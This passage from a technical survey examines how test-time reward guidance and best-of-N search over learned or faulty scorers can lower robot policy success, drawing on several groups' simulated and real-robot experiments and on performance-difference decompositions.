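Gao and colleagues measured how inaccurate such a critic can be. One of their models, Cosmos Policy, has a value head, the part of the network that predicts success. The public version learned only from replayed demonstrations. Given one state from a successful run and one from a failed run, it rated the successful one higher 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Training on the policy's own runs raised this to between 87% and 90%.

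Even after that improvement, the value head's ranking of ordinary candidates from the same state remained almost unrelated to how often they succeeded. A value head can detect that a run is going badly without being able to predict which of several chunks would save it, and the advantages in the lemma depend on that prediction. In a separate test with shifted chunks, selecting by a value head lost 8 to 10 points, about as much as selecting at random.

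### A score that is wrong in new states

A scorer can be accurate in every familiar state and still choose bad actions elsewhere. Suppose its choices are good except in one region, where they turn certain success into certain failure. If the base policy makes 0.1% of its decisions in that region, a test on 1,000 recorded decisions would include about one of them, and the average loss would be 0.1 percentage points of success per decision. If guidance steers the robot there for 30% of its decisions, the average loss is 300 times as large. Kakade and Langford's bounds contain such a factor, the largest ratio between how often two policies visit the same state.

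Even a small exploitable region can do harm, because selection can lead the robot to it. The survey *No Free Checker* (2026) therefore requires that verifiers checking robot actions at run time have no exploitable region. A few such regions are acceptable in a verifier that rates a fixed set of recordings, because no recording was chosen for its high score. Bakshi and Bose found that their learned scorers mostly ranked plans less accurately in states reached under strong selection than in states the imitation policy reached on its own.

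Reward guidance can favour bad actions even in familiar states. A five-step score can favour a bad grip in a position that appears in hundreds of demonstrations, and so can a critic that overestimates the robot's skill. Either fault can also start the drift that takes the robot to unfamiliar states where the scorer is wrong.

### Forty decisions

Suppose that at each of the 40 decisions in the apple task, the base policy has a 0.5% risk of a fatal error, such as knocking the apple off the table, and that the robot succeeds if it makes no such error. The base policy then succeeds with probability 0.995^40, or 81.8%.

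Suppose the score is the distance the gripper advances toward its next goal. The base policy advances 10 mm per decision, and guidance raises this to 11 mm by cutting corners, so the score is 10% higher at every decision. If the tighter path raises the risk of a fatal error to 2% per decision, the success rate for a 40-decision episode is 0.98^40, or 44.6%.

Even if every chunk that causes a fatal error scored zero, the guided chunks would still score higher on average, at 0.98 × 11 = 10.8 mm compared with 9.95 mm for the base policy. The extra speed also does not make up for the risk. Covering the same 400 mm would take 37 decisions instead of 40, which raises success only to 47.4%.

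In terms of the lemma, each guided chunk has an advantage of between −1.2 and −1.5 points, and these losses add up to 37 points over the episode. A test of single decisions could easily miss them, because 100 guided decisions contain only two fatal errors on average and have a 13% chance of containing none. But over 50 full episodes, the expected number of successes falls from 41 to 22.

The gap depends heavily on the length of the task:

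| Decisions | Success at 0.5% risk | Success at 2% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95.1% | 81.7% |
| 40 | 81.8% | 44.6% |
| 100 | 60.6% | 13.3% |

These figures are so sensitive because the task succeeds only if every decision goes right, so the probabilities multiply. By contrast, a robot that sorts apples for a fixed time loses only the apples it drops. Without guidance, it handles 40 apples and drops 0.5% of them, which leaves 39.8. With guidance, it works 10% faster, handles 44 and drops 2%, which leaves 43.1. Trading risk for speed therefore improves the result here, although it lowers success in the first task. Chances to retry also reduce the loss. If the robot in the first task could recover from half of its otherwise fatal errors, its success rate would be 90.5% without guidance and 66.9% with it.

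When a task needs every step to succeed, guidance can also add little at most decisions. If the base policy would finish from the current state 98% of the time, a different chunk can raise that rate by at most two percentage points but lower it by as much as 98. Gao and colleagues' selector shows this imbalance. Where the policy's own chunk always succeeded, replacing it lowered success by 7.6 points on average, and where the original always failed, the replacement succeeded 15% of the time. The selector achieved a net gain because it mostly kept the policy's own chunk when the policy was likely to succeed.

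The 40-decision example involves no state drift, since the risk is 2% at every decision. Suppose instead that guidance is harmless at first and that drift raises the risk steadily from 0.5% at the first decision to 3.5% at the last. Episode success would be 44.5%, almost the same as before, but the failures would tend to happen later. After ten decisions, 92% of the drifting runs would still be intact, compared with 82% of the runs at constant risk.

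## What happens when the robot searches harder for a high score?

To search harder, engineers raise N in best-of-N or lower the temperature in methods that weight candidates by their scores. With exact action-values, neither change could push the success rate below the base policy's. But real scorers make mistakes, and a larger search is more likely to find a bad action with a high score. Khattar and colleagues recount that in language models, the true quality of the selected answer can rise with N at first and then fall. Both their experiments and Bakshi and Bose's tested whether robots show the same pattern. More search helped slightly on average in Khattar and colleagues' experiments, though it hurt in some groups of tasks, and it usually hurt in Bakshi and Bose's.

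### More candidates with a faulty simulator

Khattar and colleagues ran π0.5 on 60 cases from LIBERO-Safety, a simulated benchmark in which the robot must finish a task without, for example, touching an obstacle or a human hand. The cases cover 20 instructions at three levels of difficulty. The researchers ran every case ten times with each scorer at N = 1, 5, 10, 30, 50 and 75, which gave 600 episodes for each scorer at each N.

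They compared an accurate scorer with three faulty ones. One had the 10 cm noise in object positions, one simulated an arm that responded too weakly to its commands, and one an arm that responded too strongly. The faults affected only the scores, because the robot itself always moved in the undisturbed simulator. The main measure was safe completion, meaning the robot reached the goal without violating any constraint.

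Averaged over the three faulty scorers, raising N from 1 to 75 increased safe completion from 43.8% to 47.0% and cut the share of episodes with a violation from 10.3% to 9.1%. With the accurate scorer, these figures reached 49.8% and 4.5%. The faulty scorers therefore achieved about half of the accurate scorer's gain in safe completion but only a fifth of its reduction in violations. Their gain in safe completion may be partly chance, because the 43.8% was estimated from 600 unguided episodes and is uncertain by about three points either way.

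Position noise hurt performance the most. Safe completion at N = 75 was 44.5% with position noise, hardly better than without guidance. It was 48.7% in the weak arm and 47.8% in the strong arm. The chunks selected under position noise had an average proxy score of 0.190 but an average clean score of 0.020. Even with the accurate scorer, a large search helped little. Safe completion was already about 50% at N = 5, and increasing N to 75 mainly reduced violations.

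In some groups of tasks, more search worsened the results. On the hardest human-safety tasks, when the simulated arm responded too strongly, safe completion fell from 82% at N = 30 to 70% at N = 75, and violations rose from 10% to 18%. In a soda-can handover task with position noise, completion fell from 50% at N = 5 to 10% at N = 75. When the robot had to put down a banana and the simulated arm was too weak, every episode reached the goal, but the share with a violation doubled from 40% at N = 5 to 80% at N = 50. In a frying-pan task with position noise, the average proxy score rose from 0.119 to 0.196 while the clean score fell from 0.004 to −0.001. The robot almost never finished that task with the noise, but its success rate reached 100% with the accurate scorer.

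Khattar and colleagues acknowledge that they picked these examples after seeing the results. With 60 cases and three kinds of error, they had 180 single-task curves to choose from, each with ten episodes per point. In the soda example, successes fell from five out of ten to one. If N made no difference and six of the 20 runs succeeded, a drop at least that large would still occur about 7% of the time.

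The human-safety result is firmer. It is based on 50 episodes per point, and safe completion still fell from 77% to 64% with 18 runs per case instead of ten, while it stayed above 80% with the accurate scorer. A similar drop in the easiest obstacle-avoidance tasks, from 34% at N = 30 to 14% at N = 50, became weaker with the extra runs. In both groups, the average proxy score also fell between N = 30 and N = 75, so neither clearly shows performance falling as scores rise.

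### A lower temperature with learned rewards

Bakshi and Bose's planner, described earlier with an exact reward, averages 256 noisy variations of the base policy's plan. Plan i has a weight proportional to

exp( Ĵ_i / λ )

where Ĵ_i is the plan's score and λ is the temperature. Bakshi and Bose call λ = 3 gentle search and λ = 0.01 hard search.

Their learned scorers are small networks trained on comparisons. A labeller looks at two recorded clips and picks the better one, and training assumes that

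P(A preferred to B) = 1 / ( 1 + exp( R(B) − R(A) ) )

where R is the total reward the network gives to a clip. This is the Bradley–Terry model. For the two walking robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper, the training data were 2,000 comparisons by crowd workers. For simulated arm tasks such as opening a drawer, a program supplied up to 2,000 comparisons with some random errors. Bakshi and Bose also compared several hundred pairs of clips themselves, shown side by side in random order. In the main experiments, the planner used the true simulator, so the difference from a perfect scorer shows the harm done by the learned reward.

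The table gives the true total reward, with the number of successful runs in brackets for the arm tasks.

| Task and labels | Base policy alone | Learned scorer, gentle search | Learned scorer, hard search | Perfect scorer, hard search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, crowd | 412 | 480 | 262 | 980 |
| Hopper, crowd | 502 | 468 | 356 | 396 |
| Drawer, 500 synthetic | 898 (10/10) | 707 (18/20) | 504 (11/20) | 1,090 (10/10) |
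| Drawer, 300 human | 898 (10/10) | 851 (20/20) | 216 (0/20) | 1,090 (10/10) |
| Plate-slide, 500 synthetic | 1,111 (10/10) | 950 (20/20) | 436 (15/20) | 1,139 (10/10) |

Searching hard for a high learned reward did worse than the base policy in every row. With a perfect scorer, the search beat the base policy everywhere except on Hopper, where the robot falls after the 20 steps that the score covers.

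The drawer task with human labels is the most extreme case. The base policy opened the drawer in all ten runs, and hard search opened it in none of 20. The drawer also stayed shut at every other temperature of 0.1 or below. Yet the scorers for this task did best on the usual test, correctly predicting 97% of the comparisons held back from training. The 20 runs are not independent, because they share five scorers trained on the same 300 comparisons made by one person.

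Bakshi and Bose traced much of the failure to 55 pairs that the labeller had marked "can't tell". When they ranked all 300 pairs correctly, the robot opened the drawer in six of ten runs under hard search. When they kept only the other 245 pairs, still ranked correctly, it never opened the drawer. Leaving out 55 random pairs instead gave six of ten again, so having fewer labels was not the cause. The planner has to choose among plans that look much alike, and the scorer learns to rank such plans from the close comparisons.

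In the window-opening task, by contrast, hard search raised the total reward from 295 without search to between 375 and 392, regardless of the number of labels. Noisy variations of a plan are usually worse than the plan itself, so the planner starts with a loss that selection has to make up. For the window, that loss was about a third of a standard deviation of the plans' true returns, and selection recovered two to three times as much. In the other tasks, the loss was 0.7 to 2.2 standard deviations, and the learned scorers recovered only part of it.

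More labels helped on the drawer task but not on plate-slide. With 2,000 synthetic comparisons, hard search scored 948 on the drawer, above the base policy, and only 319 on plate-slide.

The harm was not limited to this planner. Bakshi and Bose also tested best-of-N, with noisy copies of the base policy's action as candidates. A single noisy action earned 755 on the drawer. Choosing among 16 with a scorer trained on 500 comparisons earned only 530, but choosing with a scorer trained on 2,000 comparisons beat the single noisy action at every N. A scorer using camera images did no better than one using the simulator's state, and under hard search the robot opened the drawer in one of ten runs. Harder search also lowered the drawer result, from 842 to 650, when the planner used a learned dynamics model instead of the true simulator.

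All these tasks are simulated, and the scorers are small. Most figures come from ten runs, so the evidence is much stronger for the large collapses than for the differences of a few dozen points.

### An earlier warning from single actions

Harder search had already exposed a weakness in a critic built for real robots. *Steering Your Generalists* (Nakamoto, Mees and colleagues, 2024) introduced V-GPS, a critic trained on about 175,000 recorded episodes, with the last three steps of each counted as success. At run time, V-GPS scores the candidate actions in soft best-of-N. The paper reported gains for five policies across 12 simulated and real tasks.

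*RoboMonkey* (Kwok, Agia and colleagues, 2025) tested the V-GPS critic on 1,000 recorded moments from real-robot demonstrations, with up to 64 candidate actions for each, and measured how far the selected action was from the demonstrator's. V-GPS reduced this error by 6% compared with the policy's single most likely action, but its choices got worse beyond eight candidates. The paper's own scorer, a vision-language model, kept improving up to 64 candidates, where the error was 21% lower.

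The robot did not move in this test, so the test measures the error of single actions, not the success of episodes. It also favours the RoboMonkey scorer, which was trained on pairs of actions from the same collection, ranked by the same distance the test uses to measure error. V-GPS predicts whether the task will succeed, so it can give a high score to a good action that differs from the demonstrator's, and the test would count that difference as error.

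In separate trials on a real arm, with 40 attempts per method, the base policy succeeded 35% of the time, V-GPS 30%, and RoboMonkey 60%. V-GPS had two fewer successes than the base policy. It always chose among ten candidates, so we can't tell from these trials whether more candidates would have lowered its success rate. A large search also takes time. RoboMonkey needed about 650 milliseconds to generate and rate 16 candidates.

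### How wrong can a selection be?

A short lemma from Bakshi and Bose shows why hard search depends so much on the scorer. Take N plans at one decision, with true returns J_i, scores Ĵ_i and errors e_i = Ĵ_i − J_i. Before selection, each plan has a probability of 1/N. Selection multiplies this by w_i, and the w_i average to one. The apparent gain is the rise in the expected score, and the true gain is the rise in the expected true return. Their difference is

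apparent gain − true gain = average of (w_i − 1)(e_i − ē)

where ē is the average error. An error shared by all plans cancels out. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the right-hand side is at most

σ_e · s, with s = √( average of (w_i − 1)² )

Here σ_e is the standard deviation of the errors across the plans, and s measures how far the selection is from weighting all plans equally. If the planner picks a single plan, w is N for that plan and 0 for the others, which gives s = √(N − 1). For the best of 256 plans, s is about 16, so the selected plan could be overrated by about 16 standard deviations of the scorer's error compared with the average plan.

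The apparent gain grows much more slowly. The table assumes that scores follow a bell curve, and its last two columns are in standard deviations of the score. The last column gives the error spread at which the worst case would cancel a typical apparent gain.

| N | Distance moved, s | Typical apparent gain | Largest tolerable error spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.0 | 1.16 | 0.58 |
| 16 | 3.9 | 1.77 | 0.46 |
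| 75 | 8.6 | 2.40 | 0.28 |
| 256 | 16.0 | 2.82 | 0.18 |

A scorer with an error spread of 0.4 would thus have a guaranteed gain when choosing among five plans but not among 75.

The worst case occurs only when nearly all the error falls on the selected plan. Ordinary noise does much less harm. If errors and true returns are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, half of the apparent gain is real on average, whatever N is. A larger search would then make the robot's predictions more overoptimistic but would still improve its choices.

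Search does harm when the scorer ranks its own favourites wrongly. For a plan drawn with the exponential weights, Bakshi and Bose show that

d E[J] / d(1/λ) = Cov( J, Ĵ )

where the covariance is taken under the current weights. Lowering the temperature helps as long as the higher-scoring plans among those still in play are truly better. Suppose a scorer ranks 250 plans correctly but puts six plans that miss the drawer handle at the top. Gentle search benefits from the 250, while hard search picks one of the six.

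The true return of the two walking robots rose and fell in this way, peaking at the distance that results from weighting roughly the best quarter to third of the plans equally. On the drawer and plate-slide tasks with 500 labels, even mild selection lowered the return.

The scorer's error on the planner's own proposals is the relevant one, and the usual accuracy test does not measure it. The 500-label drawer scorer correctly predicted 88% of held-out comparisons, but its scores had a correlation of only 0.07 with the true returns of the planner's proposals. The Hopper scorer looked poor on the labelled data, yet its correlation was 0.66. The lemma covers only one decision and one look-ahead window, so a selection that passes the lemma's test can still cause a later failure.

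### When more candidates keep helping

In *DIVER*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) found no decline in success with up to 32 candidate actions. They trained a scorer on the base policy's own successful and failed runs, giving extra weight to moments when the policy's candidates differed most. The score estimates how much more typical an action is of successful runs than of failed ones. On ten long simulated tasks, π0 succeeded 83.5% of the time without selection, 84.0% with four candidates and 89.3% with 32. The success rates for π0.5 were 93.5%, 94.8% and 97.5%. *RoVer* (2025) also reports that performance generally rose with the number of candidates under its learned reward model.

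Unlike a five-step progress score, Park and colleagues' scorer learned from whole-task outcomes in runs of the same policy that would continue the task after each choice, which brings it closer to the action-value. The test also stopped at 32 candidates, while Khattar and colleagues' human-safety tasks got worse only beyond 30. In the same comparison as Park and colleagues' scorer, scores that carry no information about success did less well. Picking the most typical of 32 candidates left π0 at 82.3%, about where it started.

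N also measures search poorly when the candidates are nearly identical. *Flow-Support-Weighted Proposals for Test-Time Verified VLA Policies* (2026) argues that imitation training makes policies concentrate on the dominant demonstrated action, so extra samples mostly repeat it. With training that counters this, the success rate of a perfect selector choosing among eight candidates rose from 57.6% to 63.0% on RoboCasa, a set of simulated kitchen tasks. In *Scaling Verification Can Be More Effective than Scaling Policy Learning*, Kwok, Zhang and colleagues (2026) got more varied candidates by rewording the instruction.

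A faulty scorer can also do more damage when the candidate chunks vary more. Near-copies of one chunk usually have similar scoring errors, so σ_e in the lemma is small and even a large N can do little damage. This may be one reason Khattar and colleagues, who sampled from the policy, saw milder effects than Bakshi and Bose, who added strong noise to its plans.

### Selecting less sharply

Khattar and colleagues tested the soft version of best-of-N with 75 candidates. Before taking the exponential, they multiplied each proxy score by β / σ, where σ is the typical spread of scores within a set of candidates. At β = 0 the choice is random, which is equivalent to the unguided policy, and a very large β gives ordinary best-of-N.

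When the simulated arm was too weak, β = 16 raised safe completion from 48.7% with ordinary best-of-N to 53.0%. When the arm was too strong, β = 8 raised it from 47.8% to 52.2%. Violations fell in both cases. With position noise, the best setting was β = 2, which raised safe completion only from 44.5% to 45.8%. Under the two arm errors, β = 0.5 lost most of the benefit of guidance. The best β therefore depends on the kind of error, which engineers often don't know in advance.

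The two larger figures are higher than the 49.8% that ordinary best-of-N reached with the accurate scorer. The difference is within the margin of error, and the figures are the best of four settings tried on the same cases. Still, the difference fits the earlier finding that a short-range score can be misleading even when the physics is correct.

Changing the shape of the weights is not enough by itself. Bakshi and Bose replaced the exponential weights with chi-squared weights, which rise linearly with the score above a cut-off. At settings that moved equally far from the proposals, both rules gave similar true returns. Chi-squared weights helped mainly by moving less far at a given temperature. With these weights, a single scorer and hard search, the robot failed to open the drawer in half of the runs.

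### Changing the score

If the simulator predicts either task progress or violations more reliably than the other, giving that part of the score more weight should help. Khattar and colleagues fitted one pair of weights for each kind of error, using saved decisions with known clean scores. On the human-safety tasks where best-of-N had got worse, they compared the fitted and original weights under the same soft selection at N = 75. The robot safely completed 43 of 50 episodes with the fitted weights and 34 of 50 with the original ones.

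The improvement did not carry over to the whole benchmark. With the strong arm, safe completion rose from 52.3% to 53.9%. With the weak arm, it fell from 54.2% to 48.8%, and violations rose from 3.2% to 5.1%. For both arm errors, the weights came from 90 decisions in three tasks. The comparison also mixes two changes, because the new weights altered how sharply the choice depended on the scores. For the weak arm, the fitted weights made selection by task progress almost four times softer.

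With position noise, the fit gave the safety score a weight of zero. Safe completion rose from 45.5% to 47.7%, but violations also rose, from 8.5% to 9.2%. Rejecting every chunk with a predicted violation would not solve this, because as N grew, more of the selected chunks had violations that the faulty simulator failed to predict.

A cautious ensemble lowers a plan's score when its scorers disagree. Bakshi and Bose trained five scorers and used their average minus one standard deviation as the score. When the robot searched hard, this raised the drawer result with 500 synthetic labels from 504 to 801, and the drawer opened in all ten runs. With human labels it opened in only one of ten, and on plate-slide the total reward stayed low, at 406. The penalty works when the scorers disagree about a bad plan, but scorers trained on the same labels also share mistakes. Their disagreement understated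 the true spread of the error by a factor of up to 2.8.

### Deciding how far to search

The lemma can also tell the planner when to stop. The gain it can guarantee is

apparent gain − σ_e · s

and Bakshi and Bose prove that chi-squared weights make this as large as possible:

w_i = max( 0, (Ĵ_i − c) / λ )

The cut-off c keeps the average weight at one. As λ falls, the guaranteed gain rises until λ · s = σ_e and then falls, so the planner should stop lowering λ at that point. If the errors vary at least as much as the scores, no selection has a guaranteed gain and the planner should not search.

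On a real task, σ_e is unknown. The calibrated rule estimates it from 100 pairs of the planner's own proposals. A judge says which plan in each pair is better, and m is the share of pairs on which the scorer agrees. For bell-shaped values, the correlation between the scores and the true returns is then

ρ = sin( π (m − ½) )

and σ_e is √(1 − ρ²) times the spread of the scores. Agreement on half the pairs gives ρ = 0 and no search. Agreement on 75% gives an error spread of 71% of the scores' spread, and agreement on 90% gives 31%.

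The rule prevented the collapses when a perfect judge ranked the pairs. Bakshi and Bose drew five separate sets of 100 pairs for each task and made ten runs with each set. With 500 synthetic labels, the robot succeeded in all 50 drawer runs and all 50 plate-slide runs, with average rewards of 840 and 959. Hard search with the same five scorers had averaged 611 and 351. With the human-label scorers, the planner stopped searching for every set, and the drawer opened in all 50 runs.

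These results are still below the 898 and 1,111 that the base policy scored without a planner. The rule did score higher than the base policy on Hopper (539 to 502), but it scored lower on HalfCheetah (357 to 412). On the window task, where hard search works, the rule lost part of the gain. It limits the damage from a bad scorer but seldom produces an improvement.

The rule's result also depends on who judges the pairs. When the person whose labels had trained the drawer scorer ranked the 100 pairs, the rule relied too heavily on the scorer, and the drawer opened in only five of ten runs. With the other researcher as judge, the planner barely searched, and the drawer opened in all ten. Both judges called about 70% of the pairs ties. The remaining pairs were the easy ones, which made the scorer look more accurate than it was. After a correction for ties, the drawer also opened in all ten runs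 with the first judge's rankings. The correction does not address mistakes the judge and the scorer share.

### Labelling the planner's own runs

The largest improvement came from adding comparisons of clips from the planner's own runs. Bakshi and Bose trained a drawer scorer on 250 synthetic comparisons of recorded clips, let the planner search against it, and then added 250 more comparisons using clips from the resulting runs. The new comparisons could correct the scorer where it had overrated bad plans. Hard search scored 834 with this mixture, compared with 504 when all 500 comparisons used recorded clips. Adding the cautious ensemble raised the score to 975, above the base policy's 898 and about the same as with 2,000 comparisons of recorded clips.

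Without the ensemble, the drawer still stayed shut in two of ten runs. Bakshi and Bose tried this only on the drawer, with synthetic labels, so it is unclear whether a person could label the new clips well enough. In their earlier human-labelled data, the labeller could not tell apart the clips in the pairs that mattered most. On a real robot, the method would also require carrying out the bad plans to film them.

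## How much of the loss comes from unfamiliar states?

When stronger guidance lowers the success rate, the scorer may simply be picking badly, in familiar states as much as anywhere. Or guidance may be taking the robot to states where the scorer and the base policy do worse. The success rate looks the same either way. In principle, the performance-difference lemma separates the two causes:

change in success = Σ E_base[ A_t ] + Σ ( E_guided[ A_t ] − E_base[ A_t ] )

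Here A_t is the average advantage of the chunks that guidance would select in a given state. The first sum covers the states the base policy reaches without guidance, and the second covers the effect of reaching other states instead. In the earlier two-decision task, where the robot took a shortcut and then descended too fast, the sums are +6 and −36 points, so the change in states accounts for all of the 30-point loss.

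A new state isn't always an unfamiliar one, since guidance may just steer the robot onto the less common of two demonstrated routes.

No published experiment appears to have measured both sums on a guided robot. Researchers have instead held one part of the system fixed and changed another.

### Replaying choices on saved states

If the software saves every candidate at every decision, engineers can later work out what a smaller search would have chosen in the same states. Drift can't explain any difference between the two searches' choices, because the robot doesn't move during this comparison.

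Khattar and colleagues did this with 400 episodes from their two easier levels, using the scorer with 10 cm noise in object positions. They counted missed unsafe choices, meaning selected chunks that the faulty simulator predicts to be safe but that violate a constraint in the undisturbed one. For this count, they discarded every candidate with a predicted violation and selected the one with the highest task score among the rest. They applied this rule to the first 5 of the 75 saved candidates, then to larger sets. The number of decisions with a missed unsafe choice rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with all 75, so selection error can grow without any new drift.

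Some of the 66 additional unsafe choices may come from difficult decisions that were counted only when there were more candidates. With five candidates, the rule found no chunk that looked safe at 268 decisions, and Khattar and colleagues left those decisions out of the count. With 50 or more, it always found one, so no decisions were left out.

The saved states also come from runs guided at N = 75, so the robot may already have drifted in them. The replay holds drift constant but doesn't remove it. Running the replay on states from unguided runs would show how much of the error is there from the start.

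Khattar and colleagues counted missed unsafe choices in separate runs at each N. The counts rose from 17 to 50 in the weak arm and from 16 to 42 in the strong arm. Because the runs reached different states at each N, these counts don't separate the two causes, and neither do the average proxy and clean scores.

### Ranking similar plans in old and new states

Bakshi and Bose came closer to isolating the effect of unfamiliar states. They checked how well the scorer ranked all 256 of the planner's proposals, both in states from the base policy's runs and in states that hard search had reached.

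In every setting where search did harm except HalfCheetah, the scorers ranked proposals less accurately in the states that hard search reached. Drift therefore seems to make most of these scorers less accurate, but some were poor to begin with. The drawer scorer's correlation of 0.07 with the true returns, reported earlier, was measured in the base policy's own states, so that scorer was almost useless before search had taken the arm anywhere new. On HalfCheetah, hard search lowered the total reward even though the scorer's ranking did not become less accurate.

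Unfamiliar states don't always cause a loss. In the window-opening task, most states lay outside the labelled data even without search, and hard search still raised the total reward.

*Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (2024) suggests that drift matters more. It studied policies trained by reinforcement learning on a fixed set of recordings and compared three measures of action error. The error in states that the trained policy itself visited was the best predictor of its performance. These policies were not guided at run time, but a guided policy also has to act well in states that its own actions produce.

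On the drawer task with 500 synthetic labels, harder search raised the scorer's rating of the episode the robot actually carried out, while the true reward fell. In one recorded run, the hand rose into a part of the workspace that was absent from the data but that the scorer rated highly. This looks like a combination of drift and score error.

On plate-slide, and with human labels, the rating of the executed episode fell along with the true reward. Bakshi and Bose think the planner chose plans that looked good at the time but did not turn out well once it replanned. With human labels, the arm pulled about 10 cm short of the drawer handle. This kind of failure can happen even if the scorer doesn't overrate an unfamiliar state. Bakshi and Bose present both patterns as their interpretation, not proven mechanisms.

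### Splitting the return of an episode

Bakshi and Bose also derive an exact account of where an episode gains or loses reward, for a robot whose motion has no randomness. Let R be the total reward of the guided episode and V_0(s_0) the total the base policy would earn from the same start. Then

R − V_0(s_0) = Σ ( Δ_t − c_t + α_t + η_t )

with the sum running over all steps. The example values below are invented. Suppose that over the next 20 steps the base policy's plan would earn 10 and its noisy variations would earn 7 on average. The planner's weights raise that average to 9, and the blended plan it executes would earn 9.5. Suppose also that carrying out the first action of this plan, and then returning to the base policy, lowers the total for the episode by 2.

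| Term | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Selection gain, Δ | Weighted average of the proposals' true returns, minus their plain average | 9 − 7 = 2 |
| Noise cost, c | Return of the base policy's plan, minus the plain average | 10 − 7 = 3 |
| Averaging term, α | Return of the blended plan, minus the weighted average | 9.5 − 9 = 0.5 |
| Horizon gap, η | Effect of the executed action on the whole episode, minus the 20-step effect of the blended plan | −2 − (−0.5) = −1.5 |

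The expression Δ − c + α is the 20-step difference between the blended plan and the base policy's plan, here −0.5. Adding the horizon gap gives the advantage of the executed action, here −2. By the lemma, these advantages add up to the change in total reward.

On the drawer task under hard search, the selection gains summed to −151 with 500 synthetic labels, −373 with human labels, and +632 with a perfect scorer. A negative sum means the scorer's choices were worse over the next 20 steps than weighting all 256 plans equally.

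These sums are not shares of the lost reward, because the same future reward can count toward the selection gain at up to 20 different steps. Each plan covers 20 steps, but the robot executes only its first action. The horizon gap corrects for this overcounting. With the perfect scorer, selection gains totaled 632, but total reward was only 192 higher than the base policy's.

On plate-slide, the selection gains stayed positive, and the loss was in the horizon gap. The scorer's choices were better than average over the next 20 steps, yet the robot did far worse than the base policy. Several things can produce such a gap, including consequences beyond the 20 steps and switching to a new plan after every action. Drift can also contribute, because an action that leaves the arm where the base policy does badly has a low long-run value. The identity has no separate term for drift, which can affect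 every term by changing the states the robot visits.

### Removing or perfecting the scorer

Another approach is to change only the scorer and run whole episodes. Giving all 256 plans equal weight removes the scorer's influence but keeps the noise and the blending. Giving the planner the true reward eliminates the learned scorer's errors without removing the search. The table, calculated from Bakshi and Bose's averages, shows total reward relative to the base policy.

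| Task and labels | Equal weights | Learned scorer, hard search | Perfect scorer, hard search |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, crowd | −179 | −150 | +568 |
| Hopper, crowd | −84 | −146 | −106 |
| Drawer, 500 synthetic | −46 | −394 | +192 |
| Drawer, 300 human | −46 | −682 | +192 |
| Plate-slide, 500 synthetic | −60 | −675 | +28 |

On the two arm tasks, noise and blending accounted for little of the loss, and using the perfect scorer produced a gain instead. Nearly all of the loss came from the learned scorer's choices and the states they led to.

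For the walking robots, the loss may have other causes. On HalfCheetah, hard search with the learned scorer did about as well as equal weights, so most of the shortfall against the base policy may come from the planner's noise, though the base policy's average there is uncertain by more than 100 points. On Hopper, the perfect scorer lost almost as much as the learned one because its 20-step look-ahead misses the falls. The perfect scorer uses the exact reward, which stays accurate in unfamiliar states, so a scorer that gets worse with drift can't explain that loss.

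Replacing the scorer also changes which states the robot visits. If a scorer does harm only in the unfamiliar states it leads the robot to, a robot using a perfect scorer may never reach those states. The improvement then includes the removal of both the score error and the drift it caused.

*CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) made a similar swap while retraining a diffusion policy rather than guiding a frozen one. The robot had to open the middle drawer of several. The reward was either the simulator's record of task completion or the output of Robometer, a published model that estimates success from camera images. Training on task completion raised success by 13.9 percentage points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6. Training on Robometer raised success by 10.2 points and wrong-drawer failures by 10.9.

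The Robometer policies ended about as far from the initial policy, measured by KL divergence, as policies trained on rewards without this side effect, so the amount of change doesn't explain the extra failures. In the initial policy's own runs, before any training, Robometer scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, but above a random wrong-drawer run only 54% of the time. At least in this case, the scoring error that training exploited was already present in familiar states.

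### Pushes in random directions

Pushing a policy away from its usual actions can raise its success rate. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Guided Action Flow*, tested whether pushes of equal size do harm whatever their direction, using SmolVLA, a small VLA, on a real robot. They trained a critic for each task on 40 successful and failed runs of the frozen policy, and added the critic's gradient at each of the ten steps that generate an action chunk. Across six tasks, success rose from 60.0% to 82.5%.

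A further test on three of the tasks replaced the critic's gradient with a random direction of the same length. Critic guidance raised success by 25.0 percentage points over the frozen policy, while random guidance lowered it by 13.3. So pushing actions away from the policy's usual output doesn't necessarily lower success, and whether it helps depends on the direction. With 120 episodes per method, the margin of error on the 13.3-point drop is about 12 points.

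The two kinds of push differ in more than direction. Yang and colleagues drew a new random direction at every generation step, so the pushes partly cancelled. Ten equal pushes in independent random directions add up to only about three times a single push, compared with ten times if they all point the same way. Random pushes also change each of the 400 numbers in a chunk independently, which can make the motion jerky. A jerky grasp may fail even in a familiar position, so the 13.3 points don't measure the loss caused by drift.

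Guidance from a critic that received no camera images lowered success by 21.3 points on two tasks. Random guidance lowered it by 11.3 points on the same tasks, though chance could explain the difference between the two drops.

The learned pushes were small. In the three tasks, they typically changed a chunk by between 2.7% and 4.5% of the distance between two ordinary samples from the policy. We can therefore learn little from the experiment about strong guidance, which is more likely to cause drift.

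*G2MAF* (2026) describes a control that would suit robots better. It computes the critic's gradient using an observation from a different episode, so the gradient still comes from the critic but is unrelated to the current state. The tests used simulated multi-agent benchmarks. Random directions improved on the frozen policy in several settings there, so the harm in Yang and colleagues' experiment may not be general.

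### Handing control back

The most direct test would be to switch the guidance off partway through a run and let the base policy finish. Suppose the base policy completes the apple task 80% of the time from the midpoint of its own runs, but 60% of the time from equally advanced states in guided runs. The states reached under guidance then lower the success rate by 20 points, even without further guidance. If leaving the guidance on from those same states gives 45% success, the later guided choices lower the rate by another 15 points.

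This test measures how bad the states are for the base policy, not exactly how unfamiliar they are. For example, nobody can finish the task if the apple has rolled off the table. To separate the two, a person or a scripted recovery program could take over from copies of the same states. If the script succeeds from a state where the base policy fails, that would suggest a gap in the policy's skill.

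No published experiment appears to have run this test from states that reward guidance reached. The closest is *RESCUE* (2026), which restores saved states from failed runs and compares the two kinds of continuation. In one group of 66 failures, 14 had a saved state from which the policy could recover often enough to meet the paper's criterion, and 34 did when a scripted recovery was also allowed. In another group of 55 failures, all by π0.5, the policy alone and the scripted recovery alone each met the criterion in 25.

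A procedure for a fair handover also exists in *FailPoint-X* (2026), which restarts several policies from the same simulator state during a failure. The software checks that the restored state is exact, clears old observations and empties the queue of planned actions. Without this last step, the robot would carry out the rest of a guided chunk after the handover. *LIBERO-RECOVER* (2026) starts policies from constructed recovery states, which may differ from the states a scorer leads to.

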